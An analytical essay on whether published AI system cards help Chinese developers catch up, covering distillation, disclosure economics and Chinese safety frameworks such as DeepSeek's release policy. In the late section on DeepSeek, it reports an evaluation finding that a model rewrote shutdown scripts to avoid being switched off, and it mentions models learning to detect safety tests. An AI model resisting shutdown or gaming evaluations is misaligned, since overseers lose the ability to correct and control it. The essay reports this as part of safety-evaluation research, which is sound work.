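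Other Chinese reactions focused on the lack of access. Analysts in China at IDC, a consulting firm, warned that Glasswing members would learn of flaws and fix them sooner, while Chinese companies running the same software would have to find the flaws themselves. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, drawing on a Bloomberg report from August, describes officials who feared Mythos as an offensive weapon and resented that China could not have it even for ordinary use. They were preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Neither the analysts nor the officials mentioned learning anything useful from the system card.

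The loudest response came from 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a vulnerability-finding tool that he called "China's version of Mythos", according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). He claimed that it had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed. Zhou also complained of "one-way transparency", by which he meant the risk that Americans could scan Chinese software for weaknesses while Chinese companies had no equivalent tool. This differs from the American critics' argument, despite the similar wording.

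In The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou compares Mythos to nuclear weapons and calls for an "equivalent strategic deterrent". Anthropic's announcement plainly gave him a target and a sales pitch, but it is much less clear whether it changed the engineering at his company, 360. He estimated that the underlying Chinese models were 20% to 30% weaker than the best Western ones, and 360 tried to make up the difference by combining models with security expertise and automated tools. Anthropic's system card would have been of limited help with that because it mostly describes what a single strong model can do. 360 may also have started work on the product well before April.

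Z.ai is a better candidate. In June its founder, Jie Tang, predicted that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, so he was already using Mythos as a yardstick. Two months later the company announced GLM-5.3, for which it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and trained it further on cyber tasks in controlled environments. One would expect this of a company that had read about Mythos Preview and decided to focus on hacking ability, but also of one that had noticed, like everyone else, that coding models were getting good at security work and that customers would pay for it.

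No public evidence shows that the Mythos Preview card changed the work of any Chinese developer or official. There is good evidence that the model's existence alarmed people and gave Chinese companies something to measure themselves against. Linking these effects to the card would require finding, for instance, a Chinese team that had adopted one of the card's test designs, or an insider's account of a company decision that depended on one of its results. The lack of such findings is only weak evidence that the card had no influence, because companies seldom announce what they have learned from competitors.

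The timing of Chinese releases gives a rough indication of whether system cards help Chinese developers catch up. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released publicly four months earlier. GLM-5.3 followed in August, four months after the Mythos Preview card, and Fasano and colleagues treat those two models as similarly capable of building attacks. The gap therefore did not shrink after Anthropic published the card. A critic could answer that it should have grown, because Mythos Preview was a much bigger step forward and Chinese developers could not query it. Two comparisons by different testers cannot settle the point, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

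### Who makes the argument

Many people argue for secrecy in AI, but few apply the argument to system cards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals because he expects them to have different effects. He considers openness about safety techniques and goals plausibly good both for people alive now and for later generations. He is more worried by openness about source code and science, and "possibly" about capabilities, because it could leave several developers close together when advanced AI arrives. A developer might then lose the race by taking any precaution that slowed its work or reduced performance.

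This argument depends on the size of the lead. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra safety measures and still finish first, while one that is a month ahead cannot. If system cards shorten the lead, they reduce the time the leader could have spent on safety, and so could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. This is a more serious charge than the loss of commercial advantage, and it should worry even a reader who does not care which country wins. However, Bostrom was writing before system cards took their present form, and a card mixes the openness about safety that he favours with the openness about capabilities on which he is undecided. His analysis would support cutting some of the capability results rather than abandoning the cards.

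In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American laboratories protect their secrets so badly that China could take them, and he calls for security strong enough to resist state spies. By secrets he means model weights and algorithmic insights, the research ideas that let a developer get more from the same computing power. A score on a hacking test is neither of these. An AI Frontiers article similarly warns that unreleased models, which it calls America's greatest technological advantage, could be stolen, yet it recommends that companies tell the government more about them. Companies could guard against theft and still inform the government by reporting to officials in private, but readers outside government would learn nothing from those reports.

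Concerns about trade secrets are also usually about something other than system cards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that showing more to outside testers could let competitors steal design and training choices, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge between them. But the paper says confidentiality agreements and technical controls can probably contain the risk. xAI's December 2025 lawsuit against California challenged a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, not SB 53.

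So most of the authority behind the argument against system cards comes from arguments about other things. It could still be right, since Bostrom's reasoning about the lead applies to any disclosure that helps a rival catch up. But weights and algorithms can be protected without restricting system cards, and the Mythos Preview card shows a company doing this.

Anthropic's position is the most awkward for critics of system cards, because few American developers publish as much or are as open about wanting to stay ahead of China. In its May 2026 paper, the company argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that they should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It argues, much as Bostrom does, that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work. It proposes tighter controls on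 chips, action against distillation and promotion of American AI abroad. It does not propose that American developers publish less about their models, and it criticizes Chinese laboratories for publishing so little.

Anthropic's position would be consistent if computing power and access to American models decide who leads, as the company maintains, and published test results hardly matter. The paper does not raise the point about test results. It puts the current lead at "at least several months", which is short enough that small time savings matter. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to Mythos Preview, that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents the remark as evidence of American strength, but a critic could read it as a sign that the company had given a rival a reason to hurry.

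Anthropic's decision to publish detailed system cards does not prove that they are harmless, either. Impressive results attract customers and investors, and a reputation for candour helps with regulators, so the company would have reasons to publish even if the cards helped its rivals. That it publishes far more than California law requires shows only that it expects to gain more from the extra detail than it loses. It would bear only part of any loss, because a shorter American lead would also affect every other American developer and, if Bostrom is right about close races, everyone else.

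## The argument that system cards reveal little

Defenders of system cards judge the harm to American developers by marginal information, which is what a rival learns from a publication that it could not find out another way. If a card gives a model's score on a public coding test, a Chinese laboratory with an account could run the test itself, so the card saves it perhaps a day's work and the price of the queries. But if the card reports an experiment on a version of the model that never leaves the company, the rival could not have obtained the result on its own.

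Information can also be new to a rival but useless for building a model. A laboratory that learns how often an American model refuses questions about illegal drugs will not build a stronger model as a result. Defenders of disclosure therefore need to show only that each disclosure is either easy to obtain elsewhere or of little help to a developer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a reasonable test case because Anthropic publishes more than most of its competitors and the model is on general sale.

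### The Claude Opus 5.5 card, item by item

The table sorts the card's main disclosures by who, apart from Anthropic, could have found them out.

| Disclosure | Who else could find it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in coding, computer use and science | Any customer | The model is on sale and many of the tests are public |
| Refusals, political balance, answers on mental health | Any customer | Anyone can send the prompts and grade the replies |
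| Resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Any customer | Anyone can try the attacks |
| Ability at AI research tasks | Independent testers | METR ran its own tests and published a summary |
| Cyber ability with safeguards off | Only testers whom Anthropic admits | Customers' cyber requests mostly go to an older model |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Only testers whom Anthropic admits | Safeguards restrict the relevant requests |
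| Skill at running covert influence campaigns | Only testers whom Anthropic admits | The test used a version with reduced safety training |
| Effect of AI on the speed of Anthropic's research | Nobody without inside data | The evidence comes from the company's own work |

Customers can cheaply check the claims about ordinary work. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) gives the price as $4 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $20 per million output tokens. A test of 1,000 tasks, each needing 100,000 output tokens, would therefore cost about $2,000 plus the charge for input.

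Some results are available without an account. BusinessToday's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reported that the model scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-step work at a computer's command line, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Companies advertise such scores to sell their models, and would continue to do so if they stopped publishing safety reports.

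Outsiders can also check the findings on everyday safety, which matter even less to a competitor. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had improved at handling long conversations about biological weapons but had become worse at those about surveillance and influence operations. A rival could find the same weaknesses with a few hundred prompts. Anthropic's automated audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, would be harder to reproduce exactly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the result the best of any model the company has tested. But the result describes how the model tends to behave, and a rival could write its own scenarios to compare its model.

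Independent testing supports the defenders' argument less than it appears to. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary, and the final text appeared in the system card.

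OpenAI had more control over METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot see. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A developer that wanted to keep such results from China could refuse access or approval. Testers with ordinary accounts could still publish, but they would mostly find what a rival could find with its own account. So independent testers add less to the defenders' case than one might expect from how many there are.

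Cyber ability is the clearest example of the limits of testing a model through an ordinary account. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, an older model. A Chinese laboratory that paid for Opus 5.5 and tested its hacking ability would largely be measuring Opus 4.8. It could try to get round the safeguards, but Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and had set the safeguards to block more than usual while it worked on reducing false alarms. The card therefore contains information about cyber ability that a rival would struggle to get, even though the model is on sale to everyone.

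### What the exclusive results are worth

The most useful of these results for a competitor is probably that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier as a more capable and more restricted class of model. The previous Opus model, Opus 5, had fallen short of Mythos 5 at hacking. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this partly to Anthropic's disclosed decision not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and suspects that the Opus models' smaller size also held it back. A Chinese laboratory that accepted this explanation might have thought it needed a very large model to match Mythos. The Opus 5.5 card gave it a reason to think a smaller model could be enough, which matters to a company short of chips.

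The laboratory could have guessed some of this. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's launch post said that Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. But the guess could easily have been wrong, because Opus 5 had come close to Fable in general ability without matching Mythos at hacking. The card settled the matter, though it did not explain whether Anthropic had closed the gap with new data, a different training method or something else, which a rival would need to know to repeat the achievement.

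The biology results are less useful to a developer. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place the earlier model below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. This might interest a government with a weapons programme, but it would do very little to help a company build a better general model. The same is true of the test on covert influence campaigns, in which a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Both results compare Anthropic's models without showing how to improve them.

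The finding on research speed could help a rival decide how much computing power to give to AI agents that do research. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period, and the company judged the model far from able to replace its research staff. But the rival would not learn how Anthropic organises its agents, which tasks it gives them or how it checks their work. It can also measure how much its own models help its researchers, and that figure would be a better guide to its spending than Anthropic's.

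Such material is also a small part of a long document. Anthropic released the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same month, and its table of contents lists about 40 pages of general capability tests, 49 on alignment and 27 on the model's welfare. The internal measures of research speed and the index of the company's progress fill about four pages. The card describes the training data in one paragraph, and the description is as general as the one for Mythos Preview. The card also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, which a user could estimate by asking it about recent events.

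Even a long card leaves things out. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Anthropic's 150-page card for that model described several tests without giving their results. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025), who both worked with the research organisation Epoch AI, had already found a similar problem in what eight developers published about their biology tests. The best-described tests were public question sets, most of which the leading models had already nearly mastered. Descriptions of the other tests were usually too thin for a reader to tell what they measured.

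One of their examples came from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. In a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, but the card did not explain whether scores above 100% were possible. Anthropic also did not publish the marking scheme. The description would hardly have allowed a rival to copy the trial or an outside scientist to assess it.

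Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) provides the strongest support for the defenders. Toner leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She divides an AI company's trade secrets into models, algorithms and training methods, training data, and hardware. She then lists the information that governments and the public most need, including test results, the reasoning behind a company's safety decisions, and its progress in automating research. The two lists barely overlap, and she concludes that sharing most of the information on the second list would not damage competitiveness if companies "disclosed appropriately".

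That condition limits how much her testimony supports publishing system cards. Toner distinguishes publication from disclosure to the government or an auditor, and considers the government a suitable recipient for test results on cyberattacks and weapons. Someone could accept her whole argument and still want Anthropic to send its cyber results to the government without publishing them. However, her division of trade secrets does show that most of what a rival can learn only from a system card is not used in building a model.

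### Other ways to learn from American developers

A Chinese developer has several other sources of information, and most of them come closer than a system card to giving it a working method. With paid access, it can watch an American model work on any problem it likes, whereas a card covers only the problems its publisher selected. Free public benchmarks and capability indexes show how the companies' models compare. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored Opus 5 on its index soon after release. Anthropic's own index, published in the Opus 5 card, put the model at 162.1 and Fable 5 at 161. A customer who used both models could have worked out that they were about equally capable.

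Research papers are more useful than system cards for building models because they describe techniques. One example is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Toner recounts that researchers at Google published the method in 2015, for image and speech recognition, and that developers everywhere now use it in some form. She also warns against assuming that Chinese progress depends on copying, since Chinese scientists and engineers do original work. A laboratory that can read published research and add to it needs hints from a system card less.

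Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. Toner told the Senate committee in April 2026 that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported attempts. In the most detailed report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

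That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed for those of busy customers. At the current price of Opus 5.5, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $320,000, which would not have deterred anyone. A developer could use the resulting 16 billion tokens of text directly for training, whereas engineers must read and interpret the few hundred pages of a system card before they can act on anything in it.

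The evidence is better on the scale of distillation than on its effect. Anthropic itself decided which exchanges counted as attempts, and it competes with the companies it accused. Toner thinks those companies probably gained something, but says public information does not show how much. Distillation can provide training data and let a developer shorten or skip some stages of its work, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. Toner doubts it is the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind, and thinks several other factors matter at least as much.

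American developers have put a good deal of effort into stopping distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes classifiers that detect suspected distillation and send the request to Opus 4.8, so that a copier gets a weaker model's answers. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which it says makes large-scale copying harder. According to Help Net Security, this restriction applies to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so a rival with older accounts might avoid it. Anthropic accepts some inconvenience to honest customers to protect its models' answers but continues to publish long system cards, so it evidently considers the answers more valuable than the cards.

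Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that a particular model was produced by distillation. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Semafor, citing TechCrunch, notes that some AI experts were sceptical. Semafor's writer judged after a week that K3, despite impressive benchmark scores, was far worse than the best American models at finding security flaws and used many more tokens.

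Poor performance in real use could mean either that Moonshot copied Fable's answers without acquiring the ability behind them or that it trained K3 to do well on well-known tests. Records of queries from accounts linked to Moonshot would be better evidence of whether Moonshot copied Fable, as would a close statistical match between the two models' answers. Even if the White House was right, Moonshot would have needed access to Fable, not to its system card. If the White House was wrong, nothing in the dispute suggests that Moonshot used a system card to build K3.

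Staff who change employers can carry more valuable information than any of these sources. Toner points out that an important training secret may be a sentence long, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change companies or countries. Theft can yield even more. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had taken large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about its AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

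A thief who obtained the weights of a leading model would have the model without spending the months and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. The file would probably be several terabytes, which makes the theft difficult but not impossible.

A small leak can still do harm when there are bigger ones. A critic could add that the sources reinforce each other, because a laboratory that learns from a system card where an American model is strongest knows which answers to copy. But for models on general sale, public benchmarks usually give the same guidance. If the American government wanted to slow Chinese developers down, it would gain more from better security at American companies than from shorter system cards.

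### What a lead of a few months shows

Chinese developers are close behind American ones, as one might expect if system cards revealed a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed the leading models by about four months in 2026. This is only an approximate measure of the American lead over China, because it covers open models from any country and excludes those that Chinese companies keep to themselves.

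When DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April 2026, it gave its own assessment of how far the model lagged. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a testing laboratory in Singapore, put the model's cyber ability three to six months behind Anthropic's Mythos, which was consistent with what DeepSeek had said publicly. A company launching a product has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is. It might understate the gap, but an outside tester reached a similar figure.

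These figures do not show that system cards helped DeepSeek or anyone else catch up. Distillation, published research, hired staff, theft and original Chinese work could each have kept the lead short even if no American company had ever published a card. The most detailed card, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could not have shaped the main training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the same month that V4 Pro launched. Earlier cards could have influenced that training, but they contained less about hacking.

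These estimates are also too rough to show a small effect. If reading American cards saves a Chinese developer two weeks, a lead of four months would have been about four and a half without them. No one could detect that difference when the estimate for a single model runs from three to six months. The measured lead therefore does not rule out the harm that critics describe, but it is not evidence of that harm.

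Comparing subjects would be a better test. American cards contain far more detail on cyberattacks than on writing or mathematics, where they mostly list benchmark scores. If that detail helped rivals, Chinese models should trail by less in cyber ability than in general ability. Neo Research estimates that they trail by three to six months in cyber ability, and Epoch estimates four months in general ability. These figures show no sign of a smaller gap in cyber ability, though they are based on different methods and sets of models. A proper comparison would follow several Chinese developers over several releases, using the same tests each time.

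A short lead also limits how long the information in a system card stays exclusive. Once a Chinese laboratory has a model as strong as Opus 5.5, it can switch off its own safeguards and measure what such a model can do. If the laboratory needs about four months to catch up, the card gives it that knowledge at most four months early. Critics would reply that they want to protect exactly those months. They would be right if the knowledge helped the laboratory catch up sooner, so the dispute again depends on how useful the results are for building a model.

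### Restricted models and detailed test methods

The argument that system cards reveal little is weakest where a rival cannot test the model itself. A rival can learn a good deal about Mythos 5.1's general ability from Fable 5.1, but not about the hacking and biology skills that Fable's safeguards block. Claude Security offers a partial way around this, because it uses Mythos 5.1 to scan software for flaws and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A Chinese company that obtained an Enterprise account could plant known flaws in a program and count how many the service found. It would learn something about the model's skill at finding flaws, but much less about its ability to exploit them.

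Outsiders cannot query or distil an unreleased model or enter it in a public benchmark, so anything the company publishes about it is new to rivals, including the fact that it exists. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and it assesses an unnamed "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic redacts parts of the report, which limits what rivals can learn but does not prevent them from learning anything. Yet Toner counts data on internal use among the information the public most needs, because companies increasingly rely on unreleased models to do their own research. For these models, defenders of disclosure have to argue that the public benefit outweighs the help to rivals, because they cannot say that rivals would have found out anyway.

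Better safeguards are making more of the generally available models resemble restricted ones. In 2025, a laboratory could often learn how well an American model could hack by asking it to try. As developers block or reroute more of these requests, outsiders with ordinary accounts can learn less about a model's dangerous abilities and must rely more on the developer's own tests. Safeguards against attackers therefore also make system cards more informative to competitors.

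Test methods raise a different difficulty for this argument, because a rival can discover a model's abilities by using it but cannot discover how Anthropic tests for them. Anthropic's cards have become more detailed in places since Ho and Berg's review. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about five pages on a single test, in which the model designs sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. It also names the four tests used to measure cyber ability. A well-described test of this type could give a rival an idea for a training exercise.

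To turn an idea into a working set of exercises, the rival would still have to choose the software or biological data, write many tasks, build a scoring system that the model could not cheat, and pay for the computing power. Many designs are already public because academics and security firms publish their own benchmarks. A description is likely to help most when the method is new and the rival already has the staff and chips to use it, and only a few Chinese companies have those resources. Anthropic could withhold the design and publish only the score, but readers would then be unable to interpret the score, as Ho and Berg found with the Opus 4 trial.

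## The argument that safety disclosure spreads across borders

Defenders of system cards also argue that when leading companies publish safety information, others follow, so American developers eventually get information in return. This argument would hold even if rivals learned a good deal from the cards. Until the autumn of 2026 there was little sign of this in China. Then Moonshot published a cyber result for a new model, and DeepSeek paid for an outside safety test whose findings it could not veto. On 3 December DeepSeek issued a policy on which of its models are too dangerous to release as open weights. However, much of what has spread so far is frameworks rather than published results, and it is hard to tell how much of the change American developers caused.

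### How the practice could spread

The simplest way for safety disclosure to spread is copying. A company writing its first safety framework has to decide which dangers to test for, where to set thresholds and who can stop a release. It can read how Anthropic and OpenAI made those decisions and adapt them in a few weeks. It doesn't need anyone's test results to do this, so copying spreads frameworks and test methods more readily than results.

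People carry the practice across borders too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present a framework that Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, developed with Z.ai. They thank the participants in two workshops, one in Paris and one in Shanghai. Concordia hosted the Shanghai workshop with FAR.AI, an American research group. People who attend such meetings can learn a lot about American practice without reading a system card.

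Published results also give other developers a reference level. A laboratory whose model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks can better judge whether to worry if it knows the score of a model already in wide use. In August, for example, Z.ai compared GLM-5.3's cyber scores with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Customers and foreign regulators can also come to expect disclosure. A bank that has read one supplier's test results may ask the next supplier for the same. Lawmakers find it easier to require what leading companies already do, because nobody can claim that it is impossible. A Chinese company might then publish to sell its models in Europe, even if nobody at the company had read an American developer's disclosures.

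At least one Chinese evaluator already uses the American example to promote its services. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Li Xiaojian, head of the Beijing company Fangcun AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have outside organisations evaluate their models. Li would gain if Chinese developers did the same, so his remark is partly a sales pitch, which suggests he thinks his customers care what American companies do.

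### When silence looks like bad news

In the most ambitious version of the argument, disclosure by a few companies forces the rest to follow. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how this could happen without any law. In their model, a seller knows the quality of its product but buyers do not. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers know the seller has this information and pay according to the quality they expect.

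Suppose AI models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume each model scored 50, so any developer whose model scored higher would gain by publishing. Once those developers had published, buyers would know that the remaining models scored between 0 and 50 and would assume 25. Developers with models above 25 would then publish too, and the assumed score would drop to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with the worst possible score had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

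The result fails if buyers cannot tell whether a silent developer has any test results. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Let *p* be the chance that a developer has tested its model, and assume that untested models are as safe on average as tested ones. Developers that have tested will publish scores above some cut-off, *t*, and hide the rest. At the cut-off, a developer must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* must equal the average safety of all silent models. Those are the untested models, which average 50, and the tested ones below the cut-off, which average *t*/2:

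*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)]

The solution is *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*. *s* is also the share of all developers that stay silent. If half of developers have tested, the cut-off is about 41 and 71% stay silent. If only one in five has tested, the cut-off rises to about 47 and 89% stay silent. Buyers then assume that a model with no published results is only three points less safe than average, which puts very little pressure on developers to publish.

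When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* accepted that the company might have run tests privately, but added that "we have no way to know". Anonymous sources had already claimed that such tests existed. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao attribute the secrecy to Beijing's caution about risk information, which would mean that publishing also has drawbacks for the company.

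Unravelling also requires customers to penalise silence. If half of them reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, and the other half took every silent model to be average, developers scoring below about 33 would stay silent even if everyone knew they had tested. Real customers may be even less attentive. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release on 17 October. Fangcun did not finish its independent tests of the model until 25 October.

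Some of the harm from a developer's silence falls on other companies. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's silence strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China and the case for American companies cutting corners on safety. Chip restrictions hurt the whole Chinese industry, so a single developer that published its safety results would share the benefit with other companies but bear the embarrassment of a bad result alone.

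Dangerous-capability results raise a further difficulty because a high score on a hacking test, for example, worries regulators but may attract security companies. Developers may therefore publish hacking scores as advertising, as Z.ai arguably did with GLM-5.3, and say nothing about biology, where a high score attracts few customers.

### Pledges, frameworks and results since 2024

Chinese companies made safety promises long before they published many results. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Zhipu had still not published one by June 2026, so an international promise alone was not enough to make it do so.

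The framework that Z.ai developed with Concordia appeared in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. It gives guidance to developers of open models in general, so it is more useful as a template than as a commitment by Z.ai. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed models, because open developers lose control of the weights on release.

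In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised adversarial testing, safety teams and more transparency, much as Western companies had. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), DeepSeek and Moonshot had recently released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. The companies may have been following a Western example, or their own models may have become capable enough to need such promises. A month after signing, DeepSeek published its technical report on R1 without safety results, although its later *Nature* paper on the model included them.

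In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia published a framework and a report applying it to Chinese and Western models. This was the first substantial Chinese publication to combine a framework with results. The framework uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry.

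The approach closely resembles American frameworks. It shows that Chinese researchers could adopt the practice and carry out the tests. But the laboratory does not compete with DeepSeek or Alibaba for customers, so it had little to lose by publishing a bad result.

Chinese government documents have moved in a similar direction. The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework put more emphasis on loss of human control and the misuse of open models, and the September 2026 edition went further. Neither edition requires developers to publish test results. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, does recommend that developers and open-source communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks, according to Tse and colleagues.

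Moonshot went beyond publishing a framework in October 2026, when it released a cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% with Moonshot's measures to reduce risk and 90.5% without them. The two figures show both the model's underlying ability and the effect of the measures, which lowered the score by only about a tenth. Moonshot published the result a month after SemiAnalysis ended its count of such disclosures. The result does not cover biological or loss-of-control risks.

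DeepSeek's first broad set of safety results came from an outside tester. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not revise or veto the findings. Some were unfavorable. To avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12% with them. The report appeared in late November, about fifteen weeks after the release of the model version it assessed.

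*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that another Chinese developer, Tencent, also had two outside safety companies, Alice and Fangcun, test its Hy4 model before release. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash too, but DeepSeek gave it no money or special access, so those tests show a Chinese evaluator's willingness to publish rather than DeepSeek's.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

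DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed statement from a major Chinese developer about when it would withhold a model's weights. The fullest account of the policy is 程's (2026) article *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. The twelve-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek says it will ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

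The second question separates ability from tendency. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so, which DeepSeek treats differently from a model that has both the ability and the tendency. DeepSeek also assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, the paid service through which programs send requests to a model. Its filters cover only the website and API.

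DeepSeek then assigns each model to one of three tiers for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be in the top tier for cyberattacks and the bottom tier for biology.

| Tier | Model's level in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | DeepSeek may release after the ordinary safety assessment |
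| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without guardrails, approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk is to a level it considers unacceptable. The company estimates how likely and severe a harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the model would add to existing risks. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

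Testing without service safeguards is probably the policy's most important safety requirement, because it matches how a hostile user would run an open model. 刘 and TechNode report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release as open weights, but 程 lists it among the conditions for L2. In Concordia's shutdown test, a company that tested V4 Pro only with safeguards would have seen the model resist shutdown in 12% of cases, while people running the downloaded version could expect a rate closer to 40%.

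DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, law and product. It can invite outside experts, but the company's own staff make the decision. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to American frameworks, which also leave companies to judge themselves.

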